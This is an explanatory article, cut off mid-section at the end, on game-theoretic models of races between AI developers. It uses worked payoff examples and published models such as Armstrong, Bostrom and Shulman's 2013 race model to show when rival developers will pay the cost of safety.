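# Can rival AI developers agree to pay for safety? What the game-theoretic models say

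## What game do rival developers play when safety is costly?

An AI race is a contest in which several developers each try to build a valuable AI system before the others. Making such a system safe takes time or money, or reduces its performance, so a developer that invests in safety may lose to one that doesn't. All of them might prefer a race in which everyone takes care, but each might still do better by neglecting safety while the others take care. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what other people choose, can help work out when developers will do this. Researchers have applied it to AI races since 2013, when Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman wrote the first formal model of one. The developers in these models may be firms or states, and the basic math is the same for both.

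### What safety costs

The safety cost is the speed, money or performance that a developer gives up to make its AI safer. AI researchers mostly call it the alignment tax, or the safety tax. According to Wiktionary's entry for *alignment tax*, the earliest known use of the phrase was in a 2019 talk by the computer scientist Paul Christiano, who credited the idea to the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky.

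Training a model to be safe can make it worse at other things. Safety work also costs money for researchers' time, computing power, and payments to the people who supply feedback. Finally, it takes time to make a working model fit to release, and in a race this delay may hurt the developer most.

Performance is the easiest part of the tax to measure. In *SAVeR$^2$* (2026), a paper on safety training for reasoning models, the tax is the drop in reasoning performance that the training causes. It equals J(before) − J(after), the model's reasoning score before safety training minus its score afterwards, or zero if the score doesn't fall. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) describes the tax as a loss of capability that developers can partly recover and that is sometimes negative, which means that the safer model is also more capable. A firm's decision to adopt a safety measure that improves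 its product needs no game-theoretic explanation. LessWrong's *Alignment tax* describes the opposite extreme, a "max tax", where aligning a system destroys all of its performance and the only choices are an unaligned system or none.

Christiano's talk, which the EA Forum's *Alignment tax* summarises, also separated two ways of dealing with the alignment tax. Developers can come to accept it, through persuasion or coordination, or researchers can reduce it. The two are connected because developers are more likely to adopt a safety technique that is simple to implement and does little damage to capabilities, as *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) points out. But even a small tax may decide who wins a close race.

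Modellers represent the cost of safety with one or two numbers. In *To regulate or not* (2019), a safe developer bears a direct cost c and moves at speed 1, while an unsafe developer bears no such cost and moves at a speed s greater than 1. Other models omit the direct cost and include only the lost speed, expressed as a lower chance of winning.

### Four payoffs and the games they make

Suppose there are two developers and each either pays the safety cost or skips it. Each developer then faces four possible payoffs, which have standard names in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma* (1997):

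- the reward, R, which each gets if both pay;
- the temptation, T, for skipping while the rival pays;
- the sucker's payoff, S, for paying while the rival skips;
- the punishment, P, which each gets if both skip.

The type of game depends only on the order of these four numbers. We can find it by comparing R with T, which shows what a developer should do if it knows its rival will pay, and S with P, which shows what it should do if it knows its rival will skip.

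The answers also identify the Nash equilibria. A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices from which no player gains by changing its own choice alone. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the idea with two friends who like different coffee shops but care more about sitting together. Once both are at the same shop, neither wants to leave alone. This is true of either shop, so there are two equilibria. The definition doesn't determine which shop they will end up in, or whether it is the better one.

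| If the rival pays | If the rival skips | Game | Equilibria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skip (T > R) | Skip (P > S) | Prisoner's dilemma when R > P; deadlock when P > R | Both skip |
| Pay (R > T) | Skip (P > S) | Assurance game, or stag hunt (when R > P) | Both pay; both skip |
| Pay (R > T) | Pay (S > P) | Paying is always best ("harmony") | Both pay |

The prisoner's dilemma is the most famous of these games. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised it at the RAND Corporation in 1950, and Albert Tucker added the story, in which a prosecutor offers each of two prisoners a deal for confessing. Each is better off confessing whatever the other does, but both end up worse off than if they had kept quiet. For AI developers, the payoffs rank T > R > P > S, where T is the payoff for skipping safety while the rival pays for it, R for both paying, P for both skipping, and S for paying while the rival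 skips. Each developer does better by skipping whatever its rival does, so both skip, although both would have been better off if both had paid.

In a deadlock, skipping is again the best choice whatever the rival does, but both developers prefer mutual skipping to mutual paying (T > P > R > S), so they see no problem to fix.

The stag hunt takes its story from Rousseau. Two hunters can catch a stag only together, but either can catch a hare alone. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's version, a stag is worth 4 to each hunter, a hare is worth 3, and a hunter who tries for the stag alone gets 0. Each should hunt stag if the other will, and hare otherwise. Game theorists also call this an assurance game, which is the more useful name here because neither hunter is assured that the other will hunt stag.

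In one further combination, the game of chicken, each player wants to do the opposite of what its rival does. Chicken doesn't arise in the example below.

### Who suffers when safety fails

Skipping would be free if nothing ever went wrong. Models differ over who bears the damage when something does.

A shared risk is a chance of disaster that harms every developer, whoever causes it. Roussel and colleagues treat loss of control over a superintelligent system as a shared risk that would ruin both the state that built the system and its rival. In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) similarly assume that if either of two countries accelerates, both bear a cost c when the technology arrives.

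A private risk is a chance of failure that harms only the developer that skipped safety measures. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) uses a laboratory game with this kind of risk. A player who wins the race after choosing unsafe development may suffer a setback and lose everything earned, while the opponent loses nothing. Private risk fits a race over one line of business better than a race to superintelligence. *Mediating Artificial Intelligence Developments through Negative and Positive Incentives* (2020) draws this distinction, saying that when developers compete to lead a particular application of AI, the risk falls more on individual developers or users than on everyone together.

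### Two developers and one prize

This example is an illustration, not a published model. Two equally able developers compete for a prize worth 1, and each either pays for a safety measure or skips it. If both make the same choice, each wins with probability 1/2. If only one pays, the other wins with probability q, which is between 1/2 and 1. A more costly measure means a higher q, because the developer that pays falls further behind. A winner that skipped the measure causes a disaster with probability d, which leaves both developers with 0, while a winner that paid causes no disaster. The loser always gets 0.

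Developer A's payoffs are then:

| | B pays | B skips |
|---|---|---|
| **A pays** | R = 1/2 | S = 1 − q |
| **A skips** | T = q(1 − d) | P = (1 − d)/2 |

B's payoffs mirror these. The sucker's payoff doesn't include d because the developer that pays for safety will be safe if it wins, and if it loses, a disaster can't reduce its payoff any further.

Suppose B pays. A should pay too if 1/2 is at least q(1 − d). Dividing by q and rearranging gives

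d ≥ 1 − 1/(2q).

Now suppose B skips. A should still pay if 1 − q is at least (1 − d)/2, which gives

d ≥ 2q − 1.

When q = 0.8, a skipper beats a payer four times in five. Paying is then the best reply to a payer once the chance of disaster reaches 37.5%, but the best reply to a skipper only once it reaches 60%. Here is the payoff matrix at three levels of risk, with A's payoff first in each cell.

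| q = 0.8 | d = 0.2 | d = 0.5 | d = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both pay | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.50, 0.50 |
| A pays, B skips | 0.20, 0.64 | 0.20, 0.40 | 0.20, 0.24 |
| A skips, B pays | 0.64, 0.20 | 0.40, 0.20 | 0.24, 0.20 |
| Both skip | 0.40, 0.40 | 0.25, 0.25 | 0.15, 0.15 |
| Game | Prisoner's dilemma | Assurance game | Paying is always best |

At d = 0.2, a developer does better by skipping safety whether its rival pays for it (0.64 versus 0.50) or skips it (0.40 versus 0.20). Both therefore skip and get 0.40 each, though they would get 0.50 each if both paid. At d = 0.5, a developer does better by paying if its rival pays (0.50 versus 0.40) and by skipping if its rival skips (0.25 versus 0.20), so both paying and both skipping are equilibria. At d = 0.7, a developer does better by paying even if its rival skips.

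It takes a greater danger to make a developer pay for safety when its rival skips it than when its rival pays. Skipping raises the developer's chance of winning from 0.5 to 0.8 against a rival that pays, a factor of 1.6, and from 0.2 to 0.5 against one that skips, a factor of 2.5. The danger from skipping reduces expected winnings by the same fraction d in both cases, so d must be larger to offset the larger proportional gain.

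This isn't special to q = 0.8. The gap between the two thresholds is

(2q − 1) − (1 − 1/(2q)) = (2q − 1)²/(2q),

which is positive for every q above 1/2. There is always a band of risk in which the developers play an assurance game. The band can be very thin, though. At q = 0.55, where safety barely slows anyone down, it runs from about 0.09 to 0.10. At q = 0.95 it runs from about 0.47 to 0.90. Costlier safety widens the range of risks over which trust matters, and it also raises the level of risk at which mutual paying becomes stable at all.

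The example does not distinguish a shared risk from a private one. A disaster leaves both developers with 0, but the loser had 0 already, so only the winner loses anything. To separate the two cases, suppose that a disaster also costs each victim an extra amount equal to the prize, leaving it with −1. With q = 0.8, paying for safety is then the best reply to a rival that pays from d = 0.19, whether the risk is shared or private. Against a rival that skips safety, paying is best from d = 0.30 if the extra harm falls only on the developer that caused the disaster, but only from about d = 0.43 if it falls on both.

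A shared risk gives a developer less reason to take care than a private one, even though a shared disaster hits everyone. A developer that pays for safety protects itself from a private risk, but it can still be hit by a shared disaster if its rival skips the safety work. By paying when its rival doesn't, it also gives up most of its chance of winning and makes the reckless rival more likely to win.

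### How published models draw the lines

Roussel and colleagues find the same pair of thresholds in a richer model of two states choosing between racing and pausing. They fix the probability of catastrophe at 15% when the winner raced, and vary how bad catastrophe would be. For equal rivals in a winner-take-all race, with little uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence, their formulas imply that pausing is the best reply to a pausing rival once catastrophe is about 1.6 times as bad as winning is good. Against a racing rival, the threshold is about 8.9 times. They call the region between these thresholds Trust, the region below them Preemption and the region above them Safe Harmony. The Trust region is wide here, so a state could take the danger very seriously and still be in it.

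In the model of Abraham and colleagues, a single threshold determines which game two countries play. Let A be the value of being first, B the value of being second, and x the chance that a cautious country beats an accelerating one. The countries play a prisoner's dilemma when (0.5 − x)(A − B) is greater than the shared cost c, and an assurance game when it is smaller. With x = 0.2 and a first-mover advantage (A − B) of 1, the threshold is c = 0.3. Caution is never the best reply to an accelerating rival, however large c is, because the model assumes that both countries suffer the full cost as soon as one accelerates. A country that holds back alone therefore lowers its chance of winning without reducing the danger.

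*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, reaches a similar conclusion from a different setup. Its cautious option is not to build at all, which means certain defeat if the rival builds. The game is a prisoner's dilemma at low probabilities of doom and a stag hunt at higher ones. The threshold between them is 50% if doom is as bad as winning is good, 10% if it is nine times as bad, and 1% if it is ninety-nine times as bad. If the rival builds, refraining makes sense only when doom is certain. In the worked example, the upper threshold likewise goes to 1 as q approaches 1. In a comment, the post's author adds that the result changes if a losing developer's misaligned AI could also cause doom. Each developer's restraint then removes some danger whatever the other does, and restraint can be the best choice over a range of probabilities.

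So whether there is a region where paying for safety is always best depends on whether one developer paying alone makes anything safer. I think few assumptions in a two-player model matter more, and this one is easy to miss because it is built into the rule for who causes the disaster.

As private risk rises, the same game can pass through all four types. Fernández Domingos and Han designed a game in which a single round is a deadlock, with payoffs of T = 2.4, P = 2, R = 1 and S = 0.6. Over the whole race, with its final bonus of 100, two players who always choose safety expect 59 each. Two who never do expect 68 each, multiplied by the chance of avoiding a setback. When the risk of a setback is below about 13%, both players prefer being unsafe together to being safe together. From there to 51.5% they are in a prisoner's dilemma, and from 51.5% to 92.1% they are in an assurance game. Above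 92.1%, safety is the better choice against both a safe and an unsafe opponent. These figures apply to players who choose one course at the start and never change it.

### Why it matters which game it is

In an assurance game, paying for safety is worthwhile only if a developer is confident enough that its rival will pay too. In the worked example with q = 0.8 and d = 0.5, paying gains 0.10 if the rival pays and loses 0.05 if the rival skips, so it is worthwhile when the rival is at least one-third likely to pay. At d = 0.4, which is just inside the range for an assurance game, paying gains 0.02 or loses 0.10. The developer then has to be more than 83% sure that its rival will pay, so a little doubt is enough to prevent the good outcome. For a player with no idea what the other will do, the Stanford Encyclopedia gives a rough test that assumes even odds and favours skipping if T + P is greater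 than R + S. In the example, that test favours skipping when d is below about 0.46.

Letting one developer move first, where the other can see, solves the problem in an assurance game. At d = 0.5, if A has paid for safety, B gets 0.50 by paying and 0.40 by skipping, so B pays. A expects this and pays. At d = 0.2, moving first doesn't work, because B would get 0.64 by skipping after A paid. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy identifies the same problem in David Hume's story of two farmers. The farmer whose corn ripens first would have no reason to return the other's help, so neither helps and both lose their crops.

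Rivals in a prisoner's dilemma will therefore pay for safety only if the payoffs change or they expect to be punished for skipping it. At d = 0.2, a fine of more than 0.14 for skipping would make paying the best reply to a rival that pays, turning the game into an assurance game. A fine of more than 0.20 would make paying the best choice whatever the rival does. Rivals who meet repeatedly can sometimes do without a fine by threatening to skip safety in future. Both the fine and the threat require someone to notice the skipping. Abraham and colleagues stress that verification matters in both of their games, because a country that expects its rival to accelerate will always want to accelerate too.

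The worked example can't produce a deadlock, in which both developers would rather skip safety together than pay for it together. Two developers who both skip have the same chances as two who both pay, but they also face a danger. But if safety also costs each payer a direct sum k, a deadlock arises once k is more than d/2. Neither developer would then want an agreement to pay for safety, however much they trusted each other, and any pressure for safety would have to come from customers, governments or others who bear harm that the developers don't count.

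Small changes in the payoffs can turn one type of race into another, which is partly why writers disagree about which type the real race is. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, call the race between states a trust dilemma. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, start from a prisoner's dilemma in which a developer gets 4 for racing alone, 3 if both hold back, 2 if both race and 0 for holding back alone. They then lower the payoff for racing alone to 3 and the payoff when both race to 1, so racing no longer strictly dominates.

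The worked example is much simpler than any real race. It leaves out time, so neither developer can watch the other and respond. This can make safety look easier to sustain than it is. When Fernández Domingos and Han let players react to each other, unconditional safety was not an equilibrium at any risk level they tested, because a player who was unsafe once and safe from then on finished half a step ahead at almost no risk. The example also has only two developers, and with more of them it is harder to be confident that all the others will pay for safety. If a good outcome requires ten rivals all to pay, and each independently has a 50% chance of doing so, the chance that all ten pay is about one in a thousand. Finally, both developers in the example know q and d and agree on them, whereas real developers may hide their progress or disagree about the danger.

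The example also assumes that the two developers are equals. When rivals are unequal, Roussel and colleagues find a fourth region, Subversion, in which the leader pauses and the laggard races to overtake it. Finally, each developer in the example pays for safety in full or not at all, whereas Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman let each team choose any level of safety in between.

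## How much safety survives in a single winner-take-all race?

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) calculated how much safety remains when every team responds as well as it can to the others. The Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford released the model as a technical report, and *AI & Society* published a version in 2016. Much of the later work on AI races extends or disputes this model.

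### The rules of the race

In the model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a random capability c between 0 and μ, with every value equally likely. Each then chooses a safety level s from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, c − s, wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. The losers' safety levels don't affect this risk.

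A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival wins safely, where e is the enmity between the teams. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster, which is the pure winner-take-all race. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) point out in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* that enmity can be high either because the rivals loathe each other or because the technology is so powerful that losing is dangerous whoever wins. By their reasoning, even bitter enemies would have a low e in a race to build a slightly better fighter jet.

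μ measures how much talent varies between teams relative to the score a team loses by being completely safe, which is always one point. At μ = 1.5, the best possible team could take every precaution and still beat the worst possible team. At μ = 0.1, talent hardly matters, and the team that takes the most risk wins. Reducing the score lost to safety has the same effect as raising μ.

### When no team knows anyone's capability

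Suppose first that no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the state of AI research in 2013. Organisations knew their own budgets and staff, but not how hard AI would be to build or which approach would work. The assumption describes developers less well when their models are on sale and easy to compare.

No team can tell itself apart from the others, so we look for an equilibrium in which they all choose the same safety level s. Each team then wins with probability 1/n. We then consider what happens if one team reduces its safety level by a tiny amount ε.

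Its score rises by ε, which raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, however many rivals it has. Winning gives it s, while letting a rival win would have given it (1 − e)s, so each extra win is worth es. The gain from shaving is therefore εes/μ. Against this, the team would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in those cases its AI is now ε less likely to work. The loss is ε/n. In equilibrium the gain and the loss are equal, so es/μ = 1/n, which gives

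s = μ/(en), or 1 if that is smaller.

The probability of disaster is 1 − μ/(en), or zero once safety reaches 1. With e = 1 and μ = 1.5, two teams each choose a safety level of 0.75, which leaves a 25% chance of disaster. Five teams each choose 0.3, which leaves a 70% chance.

Adding teams reduces safety because a team that is less likely to win gives less weight to how safe it would be if it won. With four rivals, a team expects to win only one time in five. All the teams cut safety by the same amount, so each has the same chance of winning as if they had all been completely safe, but a lower expected payoff. With two teams, each expects 0.375 instead of 0.5, and with five, each expects 0.06 instead of 0.2.

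### When each team knows only its own

When each team knows its own capability, x, but not its rivals', its choice of safety is a function s(x). Armstrong and colleagues look for an equilibrium in which every team uses the same function and more capable teams still get higher scores. A team with capability x then wins if all n − 1 rivals are less capable, which has probability (x/μ)^(n−1).

Shaving ε off its safety costs the team ε times that probability. The gain takes one more step, because rivals slightly more capable than x also take slightly more care. If safety rises by s′(x) for each point of capability, scores rise by only 1 − s′(x). An extra ε of score therefore carries the team past rivals who are up to ε/(1 − s′(x)) more capable, and its chance of winning goes up by

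ε(n − 1)x^(n−2) / [(1 − s′(x))μ^(n−1)].

Each extra win is again worth es. Setting gain equal to loss and cancelling leaves

e(n − 1)s(x) = x(1 − s′(x)).

A straight line solves this. Put s(x) = kx, so that s′(x) = k, and the equation becomes e(n − 1)k = 1 − k. Hence

s(x) = x/(en − e + 1), or 1 if that is smaller.

The overall probability of disaster is the average of 1 − s(x), weighted by how likely the winner is to have each capability x. It equals 1 − nμ/[(n + 1)(en − e + 1)] when μ is below en − e + 1, and (en − e + 1)^n/[(n + 1)μ^n] when μ is above it. In the running example, the probability is 50% for two teams and 75% for five.

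### When everyone knows everything

In the third case all capabilities are public. Say that the leader is ahead of its nearest rival by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the rival can win only by dropping its own safety below s − Δ, so it would get less than s − Δ from winning. If it lets the leader win instead, it gets (1 − e)s. Overtaking isn't worthwhile as long as s − Δ is no more than (1 − e)s, which means that s can be no more than Δ/e. The leader's safety is therefore

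s = Δ/e, or 1 if that is smaller.

The leader always wins, but the size of its lead limits how much care it can take. At e = 1, a leader that is 0.3 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.3, and the race ends in disaster 70% of the time. At e = 0.5, a leader with the same lead chooses a safety level of 0.6, because its rival is less willing to take a risk to overtake it.

Averaged over all possible leads, the probability of disaster is 1 − μ/[e(n + 1)] when μ is at most e. When μ is larger, some leads are big enough for complete safety, and the formula gains the term (μ − e)^(n+1)/[e(n + 1)μ^n]. Here are the three cases for e = 1 and μ = 1.5.

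| What teams know | Winner's safety (at most 1) | Disaster, two teams | Disaster, five teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | μ/(en) | 0.25 | 0.70 |
| Own capability, x | x/(en − e + 1) | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Everyone's capability | Δ/e | 0.52 | 0.75 |

### Why knowing more is dangerous here

With two teams, the chance of disaster doubles when each learns its own capability. The strongest possible team, with x = μ = 1.5, chooses a safety level of 1.5/2 = 0.75, the same as it would have chosen in ignorance, and every weaker team chooses less. For any number of teams and any enmity up to 1, learning its capability never makes a team more careful, because en − e + 1 is never smaller than en. A weak team learns that it will probably lose, and its own safety matters to it only if it wins, so it has less reason to keep that safety.

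Public knowledge lowers safety when races are close. Two teams drawn at random from a range of 1.5 are 0.5 apart on average, so the leader's safety averages slightly under 0.5 (any lead beyond 1 adds no further safety).

At high μ, disaster is less likely when capabilities are private than when they are public. For two teams with e = 1 and μ = 10, the formulas give a 1.3% chance of disaster with private capabilities and 9.7% with public ones. Private information is dangerous only if the winner is weak, which requires all n teams to be weak, and the chance of that shrinks like 1/μ^n. When capabilities are public, there is danger whenever the top two teams are close, which becomes less likely only at the rate 1/μ.

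Whether private or public information is riskier depends on enmity, although Armstrong and colleagues present these results as an information hazard, a case where people would be better off not knowing something. Even at e = 1, the two are equally risky until μ passes 1. At any lower enmity, public information is safer when μ is small. The next table keeps two teams and μ = 1.5 and varies e.

| Enmity | Nothing known | Own capability known | All capabilities known |
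|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| 0.75 | 0 | 0.43 | 0.42 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.30 |
| 0.25 | 0 | 0.23 | 0.16 |

When capabilities are private, making the teams friendlier doesn't eliminate the risk. As e shrinks towards zero, the risk in that column levels off at about 15%, while in the last column it falls to zero. A weak team that can't see its rivals' capabilities knows that it will win only if they are even weaker, and weaker teams take less care. Holding back would let a less careful team win, so it keeps cutting corners even when it barely minds who wins. A weak team that can see a strong, careful leader doesn't have this reason to cut corners.

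At e = 0.5, public information stops being the safer kind once μ passes about 1.67. (Emery-Xu and colleagues print a general formula for this threshold with (e + 1) cubed. The 2013 formulas give a square, and the cube would put the threshold at 2.42.)

Extra teams always add danger when all capabilities are known. They also add danger when no capabilities are known, until safety is complete anyway. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) likewise finds that splitting an industry among more firms raises the risk. But when capabilities are private and μ is high, more teams can make the race safer, because it becomes very unlikely that all of them are weak. At e = 0.5, five teams are safer than two once μ passes roughly 3.8. By then the risk is only about 5% either way, so this is a poor argument for breaking up developers.

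Armstrong and colleagues concluded from the model that teams should merge, share technology or adopt common aims, and that funders should favour technical approaches in which taking risks gains little speed. They were more hesitant about information. Teams might share what they know when enmity and the importance of capability are low, and keep it secret otherwise, but secrecy can destroy the trust that an agreement needs. Reducing enmity looks the most practical of these options, since enmity depends partly on how the winner's gains are divided. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) shows that a pledge to give away part of the prize has the same effect in this model as lowering enmity (e).

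### How much rests on the assumptions

The argument for the public-information case depends on finding the point at which the second team is just put off trying to overtake the leader, whereas the other two cases balance a small gain against a small loss. It works only if the second team stands ready at a safety level of (1 − e)Δ/e, which makes its score equal to the leader's, and the leader wins the tie. Giving ties to the leader also allows less safe equilibria. With e = 0.5 and a lead of 0.2, any safety level for the leader between 0.2 and 0.4 can be stable, if the second team stands ready to win at a safety level so low that it would rather lose.

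Emery-Xu and colleagues resolve this doubt by adding luck to the race, so that the higher score makes winning more likely but not certain. They prove that the public-information game then has a single equilibrium in pure strategies (those without randomising). As the luck shrinks to zero, the leader's safety in that equilibrium tends to Δ/e. At e = 1 there is only one stable level even without luck, so the doubt does not affect the figures in the first table.

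The amount of safety that survives also depends a good deal on how much luck affects who wins. In the 2013 model, two equally capable teams that know they are equal take no precautions, because the slightest cut in safety would decide the race. Emery-Xu and colleagues use a number m, the decisiveness of the race, to measure how much a lead matters. It is zero for a coin toss and infinite in the 2013 model. Their payoffs imply that equal rivals choose a safety level of 2/(me), capped at 1, where e is the enmity between them. With e = 1, that is 0.2 at m = 10, 0.4 at m = 5 and complete safety at m = 2. A race to the bottom therefore requires developers to be confident that a slightly faster programme will win. Emery-Xu and colleagues' finding that public information can be safer than private information, even between bitter rivals, also depends on luck.

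The 2013 model counts only the winner's safety, which is generous if a developer can cause a disaster while running second. Emery-Xu and colleagues relax this assumption by letting the loser's safety make up a share of the total. When winner and loser count equally and luck plays no part, two teams with e = 1, μ = 1.5 and no knowledge of capabilities cut their safety from 0.75 to 0.375, and the chance of disaster rises from 25% to 62.5%. Each team's own safety now makes up only half of the total, so cutting it adds half as much to the risk the team faces if it wins. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) goes further by letting a catastrophe at any laboratory destroy every laboratory's stake. Gan finds that each laboratory races too fast because it bears only part of the danger it adds, a result that depends on this change.

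The 2013 model contains no assurance game, so trust plays no role in it. Roussel and colleagues do find one, which they attribute to two departures from that model: states either race or pause, with nothing in between, and a disaster can be worse than winning is good. The second departure is smaller than it looks. The 2013 scale runs from 0 for disaster to 1 for winning, so if disaster gets worse and nothing else changes, a rival's victory moves up the scale and enmity (e) falls. In a winner-take-all race where disaster is C times as bad as winning is good, e is 1/(1 + C). The thresholds that bound their Trust region, C = 1.6 and C = 8.9, correspond to enmities of about 0.39 and 0.10, which the 2013 model already allowed.

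The either-or choice between racing and pausing produces the second equilibrium. Take two equal states in their model, with C = 5 and the level of luck in their main case (equivalent to m = 10). If both race, at their safety level of 0.85, each has an expected payoff of 0.779 on the 0-to-1 scale. A state that paused alone would get 0.762, so mutual racing is stable. But if it could raise its safety just to 0.87, it would get 0.781. With a free choice of safety, states would therefore keep raising it, and complete safety would be the only equilibrium. At C = 2, the either-or choice keeps safety higher. Mutual pausing is stable when the only alternative is a full race, but states that could lower their safety slightly would do so, and they would end up at a safety level of 0.6. Developers' ability to make small, deliberate changes to their safety can therefore lead to more safety or less, which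 a model with only two settings can't show.

The model's largest omission is time. Each team chooses its safety level once, so it cannot respond, or threaten to respond, when a rival cuts corners. Armstrong and colleagues describe a ratchet in which teams repeatedly trim their precautions as their rivals do the same, but the model doesn't include this process, which is only an account of how teams might reach the equilibrium. In *AI arms race*, a LessWrong discussion of the paper, a reader objected that a laboratory's safety effort may change radically during a race, and may jump if its leaders come to believe that their next step is dangerous. The reader saw this as a reason to doubt that teams become more dangerous by learning about their own progress. The objection is fair, since that result depends on weak teams committing to low safety and never revisiting the decision.

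The economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh model what the 2013 game leaves out. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), firms can change speed at any moment, and restraint can hold because each firm expects that abandoning it would start a race. In *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), a firm that stops can't restart. If rivals see the stop immediately, every equilibrium keeps the technology below a fixed limit, provided the danger eventually outgrows the profit from continuing. If rivals learn of the stop slowly enough, both firms may race until disaster comes.

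## What changes when safety gets cheaper or one developer pulls ahead?

The less a safety measure slows a developer down, the lower the risk of disaster at which the developer will adopt it. In the two-developer example, a developer that skips the measure has probability q of beating one that adopts it, and a winner that skipped it causes a disaster with probability d. Suppose researchers make the same measure slow developers less, so that q falls from 0.8 to 0.6. If d is 30%, both developers would have skipped the measure before, but now each adopts it whatever the other does.

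Suppose each developer that pays for safety also spends a sum of money k. When d is at least 1 − (1 − 2k)/(2q), paying is the best reply to a rival that pays. When d is at least 2q − 1 + 2k, paying is the best reply to a rival that skips. The game is a deadlock when d is below 2k.

| Cost of safety | Pay if the rival pays, from | Pay if the rival skips, from | Deadlock |
|---|---|---|---|
| q = 0.8 | d = 0.375 | d = 0.6 | never |
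| q = 0.6 | d ≈ 0.17 | d = 0.2 | never |
| q = 0.8 and k = 0.05 | d ≈ 0.44 | d = 0.7 | below d = 0.1 |

A government could move the developers from the last row back to the first by refunding k. Moving them to the second row would take a technical advance or a rule that slows everyone.

Safety research can also reduce d, the danger of skipping, which makes developers less willing to pay. At q = 0.8 and d = 0.7, both developers pay and no disaster happens. If research halves d to 0.35, both skip, and the chance of disaster rises from zero to 35%. The effect of research therefore depends on whether it makes careful development cheaper or careless development less dangerous. Fudenberg and Koh find something similar in their model of two firms that can change speed at any time. Faster safety progress makes pacing (developing no faster than safety work allows) easier to sustain, while a lower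 hazard makes it harder.

### What cheaper computing power does

Real developers divide their resources between safety and performance instead of simply paying or skipping. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, model this division. Each firm buys computing power, or compute, and splits it into an amount X_p for performance and an amount X_s for safety. These produce

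p = B·X_p^β and s = A·X_s^α·p^(−θ).

Here p is performance, and s is the odds that the firm avoids a disaster, so s = 9 means it avoids one nine times in ten. A and B measure how productive the firm is, and α and β measure how fast safety and performance grow with compute. θ measures how much harder a system is to make safe as its performance rises. At θ = 1, doubling performance halves s. At θ = 0, performance has no effect on safety, and a negative θ means that better systems are easier to make safe.

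A firm's chance of winning is its share of the firms' total performance. The winner gets a prize of 1 if there is no disaster, while a disaster harms every firm. In the main version of the model, any firm can cause a disaster, including one that loses the race, though in another version only the winner can. Jensen and colleagues couldn't solve the model with algebra, so they found the equilibria numerically. They tested their claims at many parameter values but did not prove them.

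They first claim that when firms are identical, raising the price of compute makes a disaster less likely if and only if θ is greater than α/β. To see why, suppose a firm multiplies all its compute by c > 1 and keeps the same split. Its performance grows by a factor of c^β, so its odds of safety change by a factor of c^(α − θβ), which is a decrease if θβ is greater than α.

If α = β = 0.5, four times the compute gives twice the performance. For a firm that starts with a 10% chance of causing a disaster, that increase in compute raises the chance to about 14% at θ = 1.5 and lowers it to about 7% at θ = 0.5. Cheaper compute can therefore be good or bad for safety, depending on whether it improves safety or performance more. Jensen and colleagues cite one hopeful piece of evidence, a 2022 study by Yuntao Bai and colleagues in which language models' helpfulness and harmlessness improved similarly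 as the models grew, but this is weak evidence about much more capable systems.

Jensen and colleagues then ask which firms to subsidise. Their subsidies are discounts on compute, and a firm can put the savings into performance. A large enough discount for a single firm brings the chance of disaster arbitrarily close to zero, because its rivals can no longer compete and it can afford to spend heavily on safety. This result assumes that the firm only wants to win. A firm that values performance for its own sake, perhaps because it wants advanced AI sooner, might spend the savings on that. A small discount for one firm can also reduce safety, even when a larger one would improve it.

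With moderate discounts, the answer depends on how the firms differ. Suppose one firm is twice as productive at performance as the other, and the planner can halve the price of safety for either. If safety costs are high, helping the stronger firm is better because a bigger lead takes some pressure off it, but at the highest costs, helping neither is best. If safety costs are low and either firm can cause a disaster, helping the weaker firm is better.

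In this model, subsidising safety for the more cautious firm often backfires. When two firms differ in how much a disaster would hurt them, a subsidy for the more worried firm leads the other to cut corners to keep up. A subsidy for the less worried firm relieves the pressure on it, and its cautious rival doesn't cut corners much in response. The second policy is safer under many parameter values. If the firms instead differ in how hard they think safety is, subsidising the one that thinks it is harder is reliably better only when the disagreement is large and only the winner can cause a disaster.

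The model doesn't include paying for safety work directly, so none of this counts against doing that. Jensen and colleagues suggest studying contracts in which a firm gets cheap compute in return for a commitment to safety. But requiring a fixed amount of safety work may not be enough if developers can still race. In Gan's calibrated model, making every laboratory devote 25% of its compute to safety reduces the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 53.6%, while a common rule on the pace of research reduces it to 4.1%.

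### How safer technology can raise the total risk

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states racing to be the first to use a technology that would give one of them a decisive advantage. Waiting makes the technology safer. Each state's knowledge is at level 1, 2 or 3, and both states can see both levels. At the end of each period, each state below level 3 has a fixed chance of moving up one level.

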